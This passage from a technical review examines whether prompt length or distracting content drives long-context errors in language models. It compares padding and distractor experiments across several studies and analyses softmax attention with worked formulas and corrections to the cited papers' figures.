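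Three other models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, also lost next to nothing with visible neutral filler, but Liu reports this only up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B is an exception, with a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens, which means that the correct number kept about 57% of its original probability. Its accuracy was 91%. For this model, either length or something about the neutral filler does some harm even in a short prompt. The loss from masking also varies between models, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

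The claim that 32,000 tokens of neutral text do not hurt performance thus rests on one small model and one artificial task. The model has to find a statement and copy a number from it, and the question repeats the statement's words. This tests whether length interferes with finding evidence, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it clearly does not. Du and colleagues set out to measure whether length interferes with using the evidence, which this task does not test.

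### Neutral text on exam questions

Liu's experiments on MMLU come closer to that. In the repeat of the masked test, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points when the input had 7,500 or more masked tokens.

A comparison on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B includes all the main kinds of filler at a length of 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 | 1.6 |
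| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 | 5.2 |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0 | 23.1 |

Whitespace reduced performance about 14 times as much as neutral text did, and it removed about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. The visible fillers make the prompt equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. For this model, at least, large amounts of whitespace are harmful in themselves. The harm appeared abruptly, since whitespace had no such effect at 2,048 tokens.

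The drop in accuracy with the least harmful visible filler is the upper limit on the effect of length, so 4,096 tokens of length lowered this model's MMLU accuracy by at most about 1.6 points. Even that drop could be chance, because with 1,000 questions, the number Liu used in the masked test, a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so there is no such ceiling at greater lengths. The large masked losses begin at lengths where this control is missing, so Liu does not attribute them to the gap alone and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

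Some of the earlier results support this. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 20 points on MMLU with every filler that Du and colleagues tried, and such similar losses would be unlikely if each filler did harm for a different reason. Liu's whitespace result doesn't fit this pattern, because one filler did far more harm than another, but it comes from a different model at a much shorter length. Levy and colleagues padded prompts with copied paragraphs of visible, ordinary prose that contained nothing misleading, and accuracy fell there too.

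The most useful missing experiment is to test the models that Du and colleagues used on MMLU with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text added. Length would again be the likely cause if scores fell by about 20 points, whereas a loss near zero would mean that essays, blanks and gaps had each lowered scores for separate reasons.

### Padding in three other tasks

Tests on other tasks have included padding controls of their own. None isolates length perfectly, but their fillers have different weaknesses.

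Meaningless padding had little effect on success in Chen and colleagues' many-item prompts, whether it was placed at the beginning, middle or end of each item. To vary length without padding, the researchers also built prompts from the longest or shortest real items in each dataset. They used only items that every model had solved when given the item alone, so the long items were not simply hard ones.

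Across all these prompts, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. More items also make a prompt longer, so the correlation with length partly reflects the number of items. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation between length and success ranged from −0.05 to 0.12, and none of these values was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the amount of work mattered more than the amount of text. It is weaker evidence about very long prompts, because Chen and colleagues did not test extreme lengths, and the success rate with 1,000 items was already so low that extra length could hardly reduce it further.

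In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) had models pick the one misspelled Korean sentence from up to 100 sentences. More options make a longer prompt, so they also padded the prompts with four kinds of irrelevant material, placed either before or after the task. The table gives the results for 100 options in the easier version of the test. The first row shows accuracy without padding, and the other rows show the change in points for the worse of the two placements.

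| Padding | Prompt length (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A.X-4.0 | EXAONE-4.0 | HyperCLOVAX-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 2,390 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| Korean prose | 5,010 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −5.0 | −9.4 |
| English prose | 4,344 | +1.4 | −1.9 | −19.1 | −48.2 |
| Rows of symbols | 4,772 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −5.2 | −15.5 |
| Numbered list in Korean | 4,016 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −6.8 | −1.9 |

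None of the padding had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash or A.X-4.0. HyperCLOVAX-Think lost 48.2 points with English prose but only 9.4 with Korean prose on the same subject, even though the Korean version made the prompt longer. The size of the English effect is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same work puts it at 15.1 points. In either case, a researcher who padded these prompts only with English text could easily have mistaken an effect of English for an effect of length.

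Padding can also raise accuracy. In the harder version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.2 points lower with its worst padding than with none, and 13.7 points higher with its best padding than with its worst. A filler that seems not to affect accuracy may therefore combine a small harm with a small benefit, so it is worth testing several fillers, as Liu did. The prompts were also short, at no more than about 5,700 tokens.

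The third control uses black images. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a question about one image and mixed in up to five others that did not help answer it. For the control, they replaced each extra image with a black one of the same size, so the model received the same number of image tokens in the same positions but without the extra pictures' content.

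Across five sets of questions, five real images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average and five black ones by 3.2. Huynh and colleagues calculate the share of the loss that is due to content as

(loss with real images − loss with black images) / loss with real images

and average it over the five sets. The result is 69% for InternVL3, 72% for Qwen2.5-VL and 81% for LLaVA-OneVision. These percentages depend on how one averages. Qwen2.5-VL's average losses were 13.1 points with real images and 2.4 with black ones, which would put the share at 82%, but its average of 72% gives equal weight to a set on which both losses were small.

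That set is MIMIC, a counting test on which Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.2 points with real images and 4.0 with black ones, so content accounts for only 24% of the loss. Length may matter more for counting than for the other tasks, or black images may themselves interfere with counting. A black image, like a block of whitespace, is uniform and unlike most training data. The 3.2 points are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the loss caused by the extra image tokens than as a measurement of it.

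## Similar but wrong passages

In long prompts, much of the extra text resembles the evidence needed to answer the question. People include other contracts with the one they are asking about, or ten search results when only one holds the answer. They rarely add blank lines or a repeated sentence. To measure how this resemblance affects errors, researchers keep the prompt's length fixed and change the extra text.

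Results with similar but wrong passages depend heavily on whether the question still has a single right answer. A careful reader can reject a distractor, but if the prompt contains a conflicting statement and no sign of which source to trust, even a perfect reader can only guess. Some of the largest reported drops in performance come from prompts with many such conflicts.

### Four sentences that nearly answer the question

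In its test of 18 models, Chroma asked, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle gave the answer: the "best writing tip I received from my college classmate was to write every week." There were also four distractors, all of which a careful reader could reject. One was "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." The others gave the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice that the speaker no longer thought was the best.

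Chroma hid the needle in a long text with no distractors, one, or all four. The distractors add only a few dozen tokens, so length can't explain a difference between these conditions. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the surrounding text got longer. Chroma reports these results in charts without printed accuracy figures, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

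Of the four distractors, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy most when the haystack consisted of research papers. Most of the wrong answers also came from that sentence and the one about the worst advice. A model gives these answers if it overlooks the word "worst" or the closing remark about high school.

Model families also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. Both replies count as errors, but a plausible wrong answer gives the user no reason to look again. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

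Chroma works on retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. But it published the code for its experiments, and academic groups have since found similar harm from distractors.

### The wording of the question and the surrounding text

A needle is easier to find when it resembles the question. Chroma measured this resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and lower when they diverge. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions, with similarities from 0.445 to 0.775 for one question and 0.521 to 0.829 for the other.

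In short prompts, the better models answered well even with the least similar needles. As prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for more similar ones. So the models could make the connection, but did so less reliably in long prompts.

Chroma attributes this decline to length, because the question and the needle stayed the same. However, Chroma had based its questions on the most common themes in the haystacks, such as writing advice in Paul Graham's essays, and had checked only that no passage answered them. A longer haystack of essays therefore also contained more passages about writing, some of which may have acted as weak distractors.

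Chroma tested whether a needle is harder to find in text on its own subject by placing needles about writing and needles about information retrieval in both a set of essays and a set of research papers. In the essays, models found the information retrieval needles much more easily than the writing needles. In the research papers, which were largely about information retrieval, the choice of needle made almost no difference. Chroma considers two topics too few for a general conclusion.

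Sentence order had a more consistent effect. When Chroma shuffled the sentences of a haystack, all 18 models did better on average than with the original text. Chroma has no explanation for this result, which is surprising because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Shuffling doesn't change the sentences, so neither the token count nor the number of similar sentences can account for the difference.

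### Replacing easy passages with hard ones

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy changes as distractors take up a larger share of a prompt. They combined one passage containing the answer with three grades of filler:

- **Easy** filler repeats a few sentences such as "The grass is green."
- **Random** filler consists of arbitrary Wikipedia passages.
- **Hard** filler consists of Wikipedia passages that share important words with the question. A standard search formula called BM25 ranked them highly, and GPT-4o-mini then removed any that contained the answer.

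Each passage was about 100 to 150 tokens long. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Four models answered 200 questions in each setting, with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

In most settings, accuracy fell quickly as the first hard passages replaced weaker filler and then levelled off. Gao and colleagues explain this shape by the way softmax divides attention. They summarise it with the drop ratio, the share of the total loss that occurs by the time hard passages make up 10% of the filler:

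D = (A_0 − A_10) / (A_0 − A_100)

If every hard passage did equal harm, making 10% of the passages hard would cause a tenth of the accuracy loss seen when all of them are hard. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with easy filler making up the rest, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% with no hard passages, 72.5% with 10% and 62.0% with 100%. It lost 14.5 of the 25.0 points by the 10% mark, a ratio of 0.58. Gao and colleagues attribute this figure to Qwen2.5-7B, but that model's scores of 68.0%, 45.5% and 32.5% give 0.63.

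The comparison with a drop of ink can mislead, because 10% of a 128,000-token prompt is about 100 passages. When about ten passages, or 1% of the prompt, were similar but wrong, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 18 points on TriviaQA.

The ratio is also unreliable when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA with random filler, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0%, 43.5% and 48.0%. The total loss was 1 point, so the ratio was 5.5, which would mean that the first tenth of the hard passages caused 550% of the loss.

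### Whether length makes distractors worse

Accuracy in the same experiment can also show how length and distractors combine. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four question sets. In the 3% column, hard passages make up 3% of the filler and the repeated sentences make up the rest.

| Model | 4,000 tokens, repeated sentences (%) | 4,000 tokens, all hard (%) | 128,000 tokens, repeated sentences (%) | 128,000 tokens, 3% hard (%) | 128,000 tokens, all hard (%) |
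|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 82.1 | 86.3 | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 51.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.6 | 89.8 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 78.4 |

Adding 124,000 tokens of repeated sentences did not change the score of Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model. This extends Liu's result with neutral filler to a much larger model, real questions and prompts four times as long. When the same number of added tokens came from hard passages, the model's score fell by 11.4 points. The three smaller models lost between 6 and 19 points even with repeated sentences, so length itself may do them some harm.

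Three per cent of a 128,000-token prompt is roughly 4,000 tokens, about as much hard text as the short prompts contained. Comparing the two conditions therefore shows whether the same amount of hard text does more harm in a longer prompt. Llama-3.2-1B lost 21.5 points in both. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.0 points in the short prompts and 8.3 in the long ones, while Qwen3-Next-80B lost about 5 and 7 respectively. Each average is based on 800 answers, so differences this small could be due to chance.

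With the same amount of distracting text, Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.9 points in the short prompt and 24.6 in the long one, consistent with Chroma's finding that distractors do more damage in longer prompts. For the other three models, the amount of hard text seems to matter more than the length of the prompt.

On HotpotQA, hard passages, which resemble the question, did almost no more harm than random Wikipedia passages. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% with repeated sentences and 69.0% with either hard or random passages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% with repeated sentences, 48.0% with hard passages and 49.0% with random ones. On the other three sets, random passages lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's score by at most 1.5 points compared with repeated sentences, while hard passages lowered it by between 12.5 and 18 points.

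GPT-4o-mini checked whether the hard passages contained the accepted answer, but not whether they supported a different answer to the same question. For example, if a question asks about a person with a common name, a passage about someone else with that name could support a different answer. Some of the errors may therefore come from real conflicts between passages, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many hard passages had this problem.

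### Fixing the number of passages, or only the length

The repeated sentences that Gao and colleagues used are monotonous and nearly empty, so they differ from hard passages in more than resemblance. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of real text instead. Each prompt had 20 Wikipedia excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the excerpts that BM25 ranked highest. In the control, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with excerpts that BM25 ranked much lower. They removed every other excerpt that contained the answer.

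The table shows how often two small models gave exactly the accepted answer.

| Model | Right excerpt alone (%) | With 19 hard excerpts (%) | With 4 hard and 15 weaker excerpts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

With the weaker excerpts, Phi-2 recovered 6.0 of the 28.0 points it had lost, and Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 4.5 of 29.5. The prompts in the last two columns are almost equally long, so length can't explain the recovery. Resemblance probably explains more of the loss than the points recovered, because four hard excerpts remained. The rest of the loss could come from the number of excerpts or from the roughly 1,500 tokens of text.

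Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain of 4.5 points could be chance. On a looser measure, whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply, it gained 9.0 points and Phi-2 gained 7.0, and neither gain is likely to be chance. When the excerpts were 80 words long instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing on exact answers. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the context that supports the right answer.

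The number of documents can matter even when the amount of text stays the same. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) tested models on questions that require facts from two to four documents. It kept the evidence in the same position and the prompt at the same length, using longer documents when there were fewer of them. As the number of documents rose, most models' scores fell, by up to 20%. On prompts of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.37 with only the documents it needed and 0.28 with 20 documents, where 1 means the answer's words match the reference perfectly. Qwen2.5 showed no such decline.

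These extra documents came from a search for related text. When the experimenters used random Wikipedia paragraphs instead, adding documents raised the large models' scores on one question set and lowered them sharply on the other. The number of documents alone therefore does not predict whether scores will rise or fall. The prompts averaged only about 1,800 to 2,400 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long ones.

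The position of the evidence may also affect how much distractors matter. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, tested Gemma-3-4B on 40 questions from the 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues. When the passage containing the answer came first, the model answered 55.0% of the questions correctly with 10 passages, 52.5% with 20 and 55.0% with 30. When that passage was further down among 20, the model answered 32.5% to 40.0% correctly. With so few questions, a moderate effect of the number of passages could easily go undetected.

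### Prompts with no single right answer

Accuracy falls most when the wrong text has the same format as the evidence. Liu's test asks for the secret code of the river. Neutral filler barely lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, but when statements in the format of the evidence, each giving a code for some noun, replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The filler was flawed because its nouns came at random from a list of 51 that included the noun in the question, so some statements gave the river a different code. The average prompt contained 0.8 of these conflicting statements at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and 50.5 at 32,768. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one. Nothing in the prompt showed which code was right, so even a reader who understood every word would have had to guess.

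Part of the measured loss is therefore unavoidable. If a model cannot distinguish the right code from *n* rivals, its lowest possible average loss on Liu's logarithmic measure is ln(n + 1), which it achieves by giving each code a probability of 1/(n + 1). That is 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39 for one, two and three rivals. Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean losses at 2,048 tokens were 1.37, 2.24 and 2.48, so about half of each was unavoidable. The other half does not necessarily mean that the model misread the prompt, because a model that strongly favors one of several equally plausible codes also has a higher average loss than one that gives them equal probability.

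In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the shared format caused few errors by itself. All five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly when there was no conflict, compared with 25% to 52% when there was at least one. In a separate test, Liu inserted up to five statements that shared the format but never the noun, and the number of these statements explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the loss.

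Same-format text did little harm in short prompts. Liu has no comparable measurement for longer ones, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict. Excluding the question's noun from the filler's list would avoid these conflicts. Until someone repeats the test that way, the accuracy of 11% to 21% mainly reflects contradictions in the prompts. Contradictions also occur in practice, for example when a folder contains an old and a new price list, but the user can usually say which one applies.

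Ghaffari and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma-3-4B. They surrounded a sentence stating a secret code with 50 other sentences, some of which were decoys with identical wording but a different number. The table compares the model's accuracy, from 15 attempts per column, with the accuracy expected from picking one of the codes at random.

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
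|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random choice (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With so few attempts, the two rows are hard to tell apart. Ghaffari and colleagues emphasise that the first few decoys cause most of the drop in accuracy, but a model choosing at random among the codes would show the same pattern, because one decoy halves the chance of a right answer and the fiftieth hardly changes it. When the other sentences gave codes under a different label, such as "backup code", even the small model Gemma-3-4B made no mistakes with up to 100 of them.

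Their test of GPT-4o is harder to judge. They placed a fact and several decoys with the same phrasing in passages from a novel, and GPT-4o had to tell from the story which value the question meant. It answered all ten questions correctly with 100 surrounding sentences and eight of ten with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Each wrong answer was one of the decoys. However, the drop was only two answers out of ten, and the description of the test does not show that the story always made clear which value was right.

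### Similar records when the question has one answer

Excluding the self-contradictory prompts weakens the evidence that similar text causes errors, but does not eliminate it. A careful reader could reject all of Chroma's distractors. Contradictions are also unlikely to be the main cause of the losses that Gao and colleagues and Repantis and colleagues found, although neither group fully screened for them.

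Ghaffari and colleagues also ran a fixed-length test in which every question had one answer. Each prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. One question was which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The other 299 records were about unrelated objects, other facts from the same fictional world, the castles of clearly different characters (written in the same format), or characters with the same surname. The model had to give the answer and cite the record it came from.

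Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly except in the same-format condition, where it scored 88.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 96.7% there, 98.3% with shared surnames and 100% in the other two conditions. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, so its mistakes came from using evidence incorrectly after finding it. Claude's errors were different, since the share of right records it cited also fell to 88.9%.

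The same-format records caused more errors than records about people with the same surname, even though the surname records seem more confusing. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that a different first name is still a clear clue that the record is about someone else, but they did not test this.

Only Claude's drop is statistically significant, and it amounts to four errors in 36 answers. About a third of the requests to Claude failed for technical reasons, and the failures may not have been random. The characters are also famous, so a model could know some answers without reading the records, which would make the measured drop too small. Every prompt had about 20,000 tokens, so the test cannot show whether same-format records cause more errors as prompts grow.

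## How attention turns length and competition into errors

Gao and colleagues' largest model lost no accuracy when they added 124,000 tokens of repeated sentences, but it did lose accuracy when they added the same number of tokens from hard passages. The softmax step in attention may explain the difference, because tokens with higher scores take more attention away from the evidence.

### The share left for the evidence

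Suppose a prompt has G tokens of evidence and F tokens of filler, and a fraction p of the filler is hard distractors. Every evidence token has the attention score s. Easy filler scores lower by the margin m_e, and hard filler scores lower by the smaller margin m_h. Softmax then gives the evidence

share = G e^s / (G e^s + (1 − p) F e^(s − m_e) + p F e^(s − m_h))

Dividing the top and bottom by G e^s gives

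share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb), where a = (F/G) e^(−m_e) and b = (F/G) e^(−m_h)

The question, the instructions and the first token of the prompt also receive attention, which would add a constant to the denominator. The formula omits this constant because it doesn't grow with the filler.

Gao and colleagues print the same formula, except with F in place of F/G. Their proof drops the number of evidence tokens, G, because the evidence is short compared with the filler. This is a mistake because G multiplies the weight of the evidence however short it is. Without G, the formula in effect describes evidence of a single token. For 125 tokens of evidence, 128,000 tokens of easy filler and a margin of 8, the printed formula gives the evidence 2% of the attention, while the corrected formula gives it 74%.

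The correction doesn't affect their main conclusion that the share falls steeply at first and then levels off. The denominator, D = 1 + a + p(b − a), grows linearly with p, so the share has slope −(b − a)/D² and second derivative 2(b − a)²/D³. Because b is larger than a, the slope is always negative and the second derivative positive, so the curve is convex. The first hard passages compete mostly with weak filler, while later ones also take attention from the hard passages already there.

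### A worked example

The table applies the formula to 125 tokens of evidence, with margins of 8 for easy filler and 2.2 for hard filler. These margins lie within the ranges that Gao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, so the last column gives that model's accuracy on Natural Questions at the matching prompt length.

| Filler (tokens) | Hard share of filler | Calculated share of attention on evidence | Measured accuracy (%) |
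|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | None | 0.99 | 89.0 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 0.73 | 89.5 |
| 4,000 | All | 0.22 | 82.5 |
| 128,000 | None | 0.74 | 87.0 |
| 128,000 | 1% | 0.40 | 85.5 |
| 128,000 | 3% | 0.21 | 78.0 |
| 128,000 | 10% | 0.08 | 72.5 |
| 128,000 | All | 0.01 | 62.0 |

Length and content multiply each other's effect. This is easiest to see in the ratio of attention on the filler to attention on the evidence:

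(1 − share) / share = (F/G) × ((1 − p) e^(−m_e) + p e^(−m_h))

The first factor depends only on length and the second only on content. Making the filler 32 times as long multiplies the ratio by 32, and making a tenth of it hard multiplies the ratio by 34. Either change alone leaves the evidence with almost three quarters of the attention. Together they multiply the ratio by almost 1,100 and leave the evidence with 8% of the attention.

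Measured accuracy falls in nearly the same order as the calculated share of attention on the evidence, whether the cause is length, content or both. The match is only rough, because each accuracy figure comes from 200 questions and the real margins vary. The model still answered 62% of the questions correctly when the formula gives the evidence about 1% of the attention. It may have learned many of those answers in training, or used parts of its attention with larger margins.

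The formula also predicts that the early drop will be much sharper in long prompts. Raising the share of hard filler from zero to 10% accounts for a third of the total fall in attention at 4,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000.

### A fixed share or a fixed number of hard passages

When a user lengthens a prompt by adding more search results, the number of hard passages also grows. In the example, 10% of the filler is hard, so the hard tokens increase from 400 in the short prompt to 12,800 in the long one, and the evidence's share of attention falls from 0.73 to 0.08. If the user instead adds only easy text, the hard tokens stay at 400 and the share falls only to 0.59.

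By this formula, a fixed set of distractors takes away less attention in a long prompt than in a short one. The 400 hard tokens lower the share by 0.26 when there are 4,000 tokens of filler and by 0.15 when there are 128,000. Chroma, however, found that the same few distractors reduced accuracy more as the surrounding text grew. Both results can hold if accuracy drops only when the share falls below some level, because the filler in a long prompt has already brought the share closer to that level.

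A second comparison is harder to reconcile with the formula, which gives the evidence nearly the same share of attention in a 4,000-token prompt made up entirely of hard filler as in a 128,000-token prompt with 3% hard filler. Llama-3.1-8B had similar accuracy on the two prompts, at 82.5% and 78.0%, but the smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 57.5% on the short prompt and 29.5% on the long one. Either the smaller model's margins shrink as prompts grow, or length reduces its accuracy in some way that the formula leaves out.

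### Margins measured inside a model

A model runs several attention calculations in parallel, each called an attention head, and only a few heads specialise in finding information in the prompt. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads, usually fewer than 5% of all heads, which focus on an earlier occurrence of the word the model is about to write. A related group directs attention from the question to the relevant part of the prompt.

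Gao and colleagues used 50 questions to find heads of this second kind, those that scored the evidence highest, and measured the margins on the other 150. These heads made up about 1% to 2% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence scored about 7 to 10 higher than easy filler and about 2 to 3 higher than hard passages. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so one hard token gets as much attention weight as about 340 easy ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap was 6.52.

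The gap fell from 8.0 when 1% of the filler was hard to 4.1 when 90% was, so a hard token weighed as much as 2,980 easy ones in the first case and 60 in the second. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes the first hard passages even more damaging than a formula with fixed margins implies. But they selected the heads separately for each mixture, which could explain some of the change.

Their margins are also differences between average scores, whereas softmax sums the exponentials of the scores. Two tokens that score 0 and 6 have the same average as two that both score 3, but their combined weight is 404 rather than 40. A distractor with a few very high-scoring words can therefore draw much more attention than its average margin suggests.

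### Why a fixed margin eventually fails

If the margins stay the same, the evidence's share of attention approaches zero as filler accumulates. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result, which they call dispersion, in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores in a prompt of n tokens differ by at most δ, no token can receive a share larger than e^δ/n. They also showed that every head that applies softmax to the whole prompt has such a δ, because a model's vocabulary is finite.

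Dispersion needs no distractors, so even neutral text must eventually draw attention away from any single token. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this matters. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across heads and reached 14.78 in the widest. A head with the average spread can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of 4,000 tokens, while for the head with the widest spread, the limit has no effect below about 2.6 million tokens.

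Their own demonstration combines length with competition. A small network trained to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16 was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items close to the largest, so the network had to make finer distinctions as well as search through more items.

How fast the margin must grow depends on assumptions about the competing tokens. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the worst case, in which every other token scores as close to the evidence as the margin allows. To guarantee a single evidence token half of the attention among T tokens, the margin must then be at least ln(T − 1), which is about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

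Ghaffari and colleagues treat the distractors' scores as random instead. Their extreme-value theorem makes three assumptions:

- One item contains the evidence, and its score never exceeds a fixed value γ.
- The scores of the N distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- If the evidence's share of attention is below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly with a probability of at most a₀, which could be the rate of lucky guesses.

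Accuracy then cannot exceed

a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(B/σ)^N, where B = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and τ is the softmax temperature, which divides every score and is normally 1. A single distractor that scores above B pushes the evidence's share below ρ, so the share can stay at or above ρ only if all N distractors score below B. Because the draws are independent, the probability of that is Φ(B/σ)^N.

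If σ = 1, τ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a₀ = 0, then B equals γ. When γ is 3, a single distractor has a 99.87% chance of staying below 3, but the chance that all of them do is 87% for 100 distractors and 26% for 1,000. To keep the limit on accuracy at 90%, γ has to be about 3.1 for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.2 for a million.

The requirement grows this slowly because high scores are rare in a normal distribution. The chance of a score above x shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²), so the expected number of distractors above x is roughly N times that. This expected number reaches 1 when x is σ√(2 ln N), and the highest of N scores typically lies near that value. The evidence's score has to rise with this highest score, so its required lead over the average distractor grows as the square root of log N.

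Meeting this requirement does not guarantee success, because the theorem covers only the strongest distractor. With σ = 1, the average of e raised to a distractor's score is 1.65, so 10,000 distractors together add about 16,500 to the softmax denominator. The evidence then needs a score of about 9.7 to keep half of the attention, more than twice the 4.3 from the theorem. The score needed to outweigh all the distractors together grows with log N itself, as in the worst case. Ghaffari and colleagues mention this cumulative effect but leave it out of their limit.

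Theorists similarly disagree about how much a model should sharpen its attention as prompts grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive a factor of log n for a prompt of n tokens, while other analyses derive the square root or the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by proving that the right factor depends on how many competing tokens have scores within each distance of the top score. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that the factor depends on the tokens closest to a match rather than on overall features of the prompt.

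### Counting only the distractors that compete

Ghaffari and colleagues make the same distinction when they apply their theorem to real prompts. They interpret N as the effective distractor count, the number of distractors whose scores have a real chance of coming near the evidence's score. A 100,000-token prompt may have an effective count of three, while a short list of nearly identical records may have a much higher one. This interpretation fits the experiments with similar passages, but Ghaffari and colleagues set no cut-off for a "real chance" and did not measure the count in any of their tests.

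A test of the theorem's statistical assumptions used Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, with one evidence sentence among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences. The raw scores were not available, so the test used the logarithm of the attention each distractor received. These values were not normally distributed, and with 100 distractors they were not independent in either model.

The largest value still came close to √(2 ln N) in most cases. For Llama-3-8B, the average maximum was 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 with 20, 50 and 100 sentences, against predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. Gemma-3-4B was equally close with 20 and 100 sentences, but its maximum with 50 was 4.18. The agreement is partly luck, because √(2 ln N) is only accurate for very large N. The expected maximum of 100 independent standard normal draws is about 2.51, so Llama's 2.96 is higher than the theorem's assumptions imply. The sentences were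 generic filler and Gemma answered all 30 questions correctly, so this check provides no evidence on whether high distractor scores cause errors.

### Attention and errors in 126,473 trials

Liu measured attention and errors in the same trials, using the test that hides the secret code of the river among other statements. For each of five small models, Liu picked the eight attention heads that put the most attention on the evidence in the short prompt. The attention mass on the evidence is the share of attention that goes from the last token of the question to the evidence, averaged over these eight heads.

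With competing statements in the prompt, this share fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. Across 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much the log-probability of the right code dropped. The logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. For prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and length explained 2%. For Llama-3.2-3B, attention explained 33% and length 3%.

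The relation has a threshold. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. Liu found different thresholds in other models. Such a threshold would explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost no accuracy in the worked example when its calculated share fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

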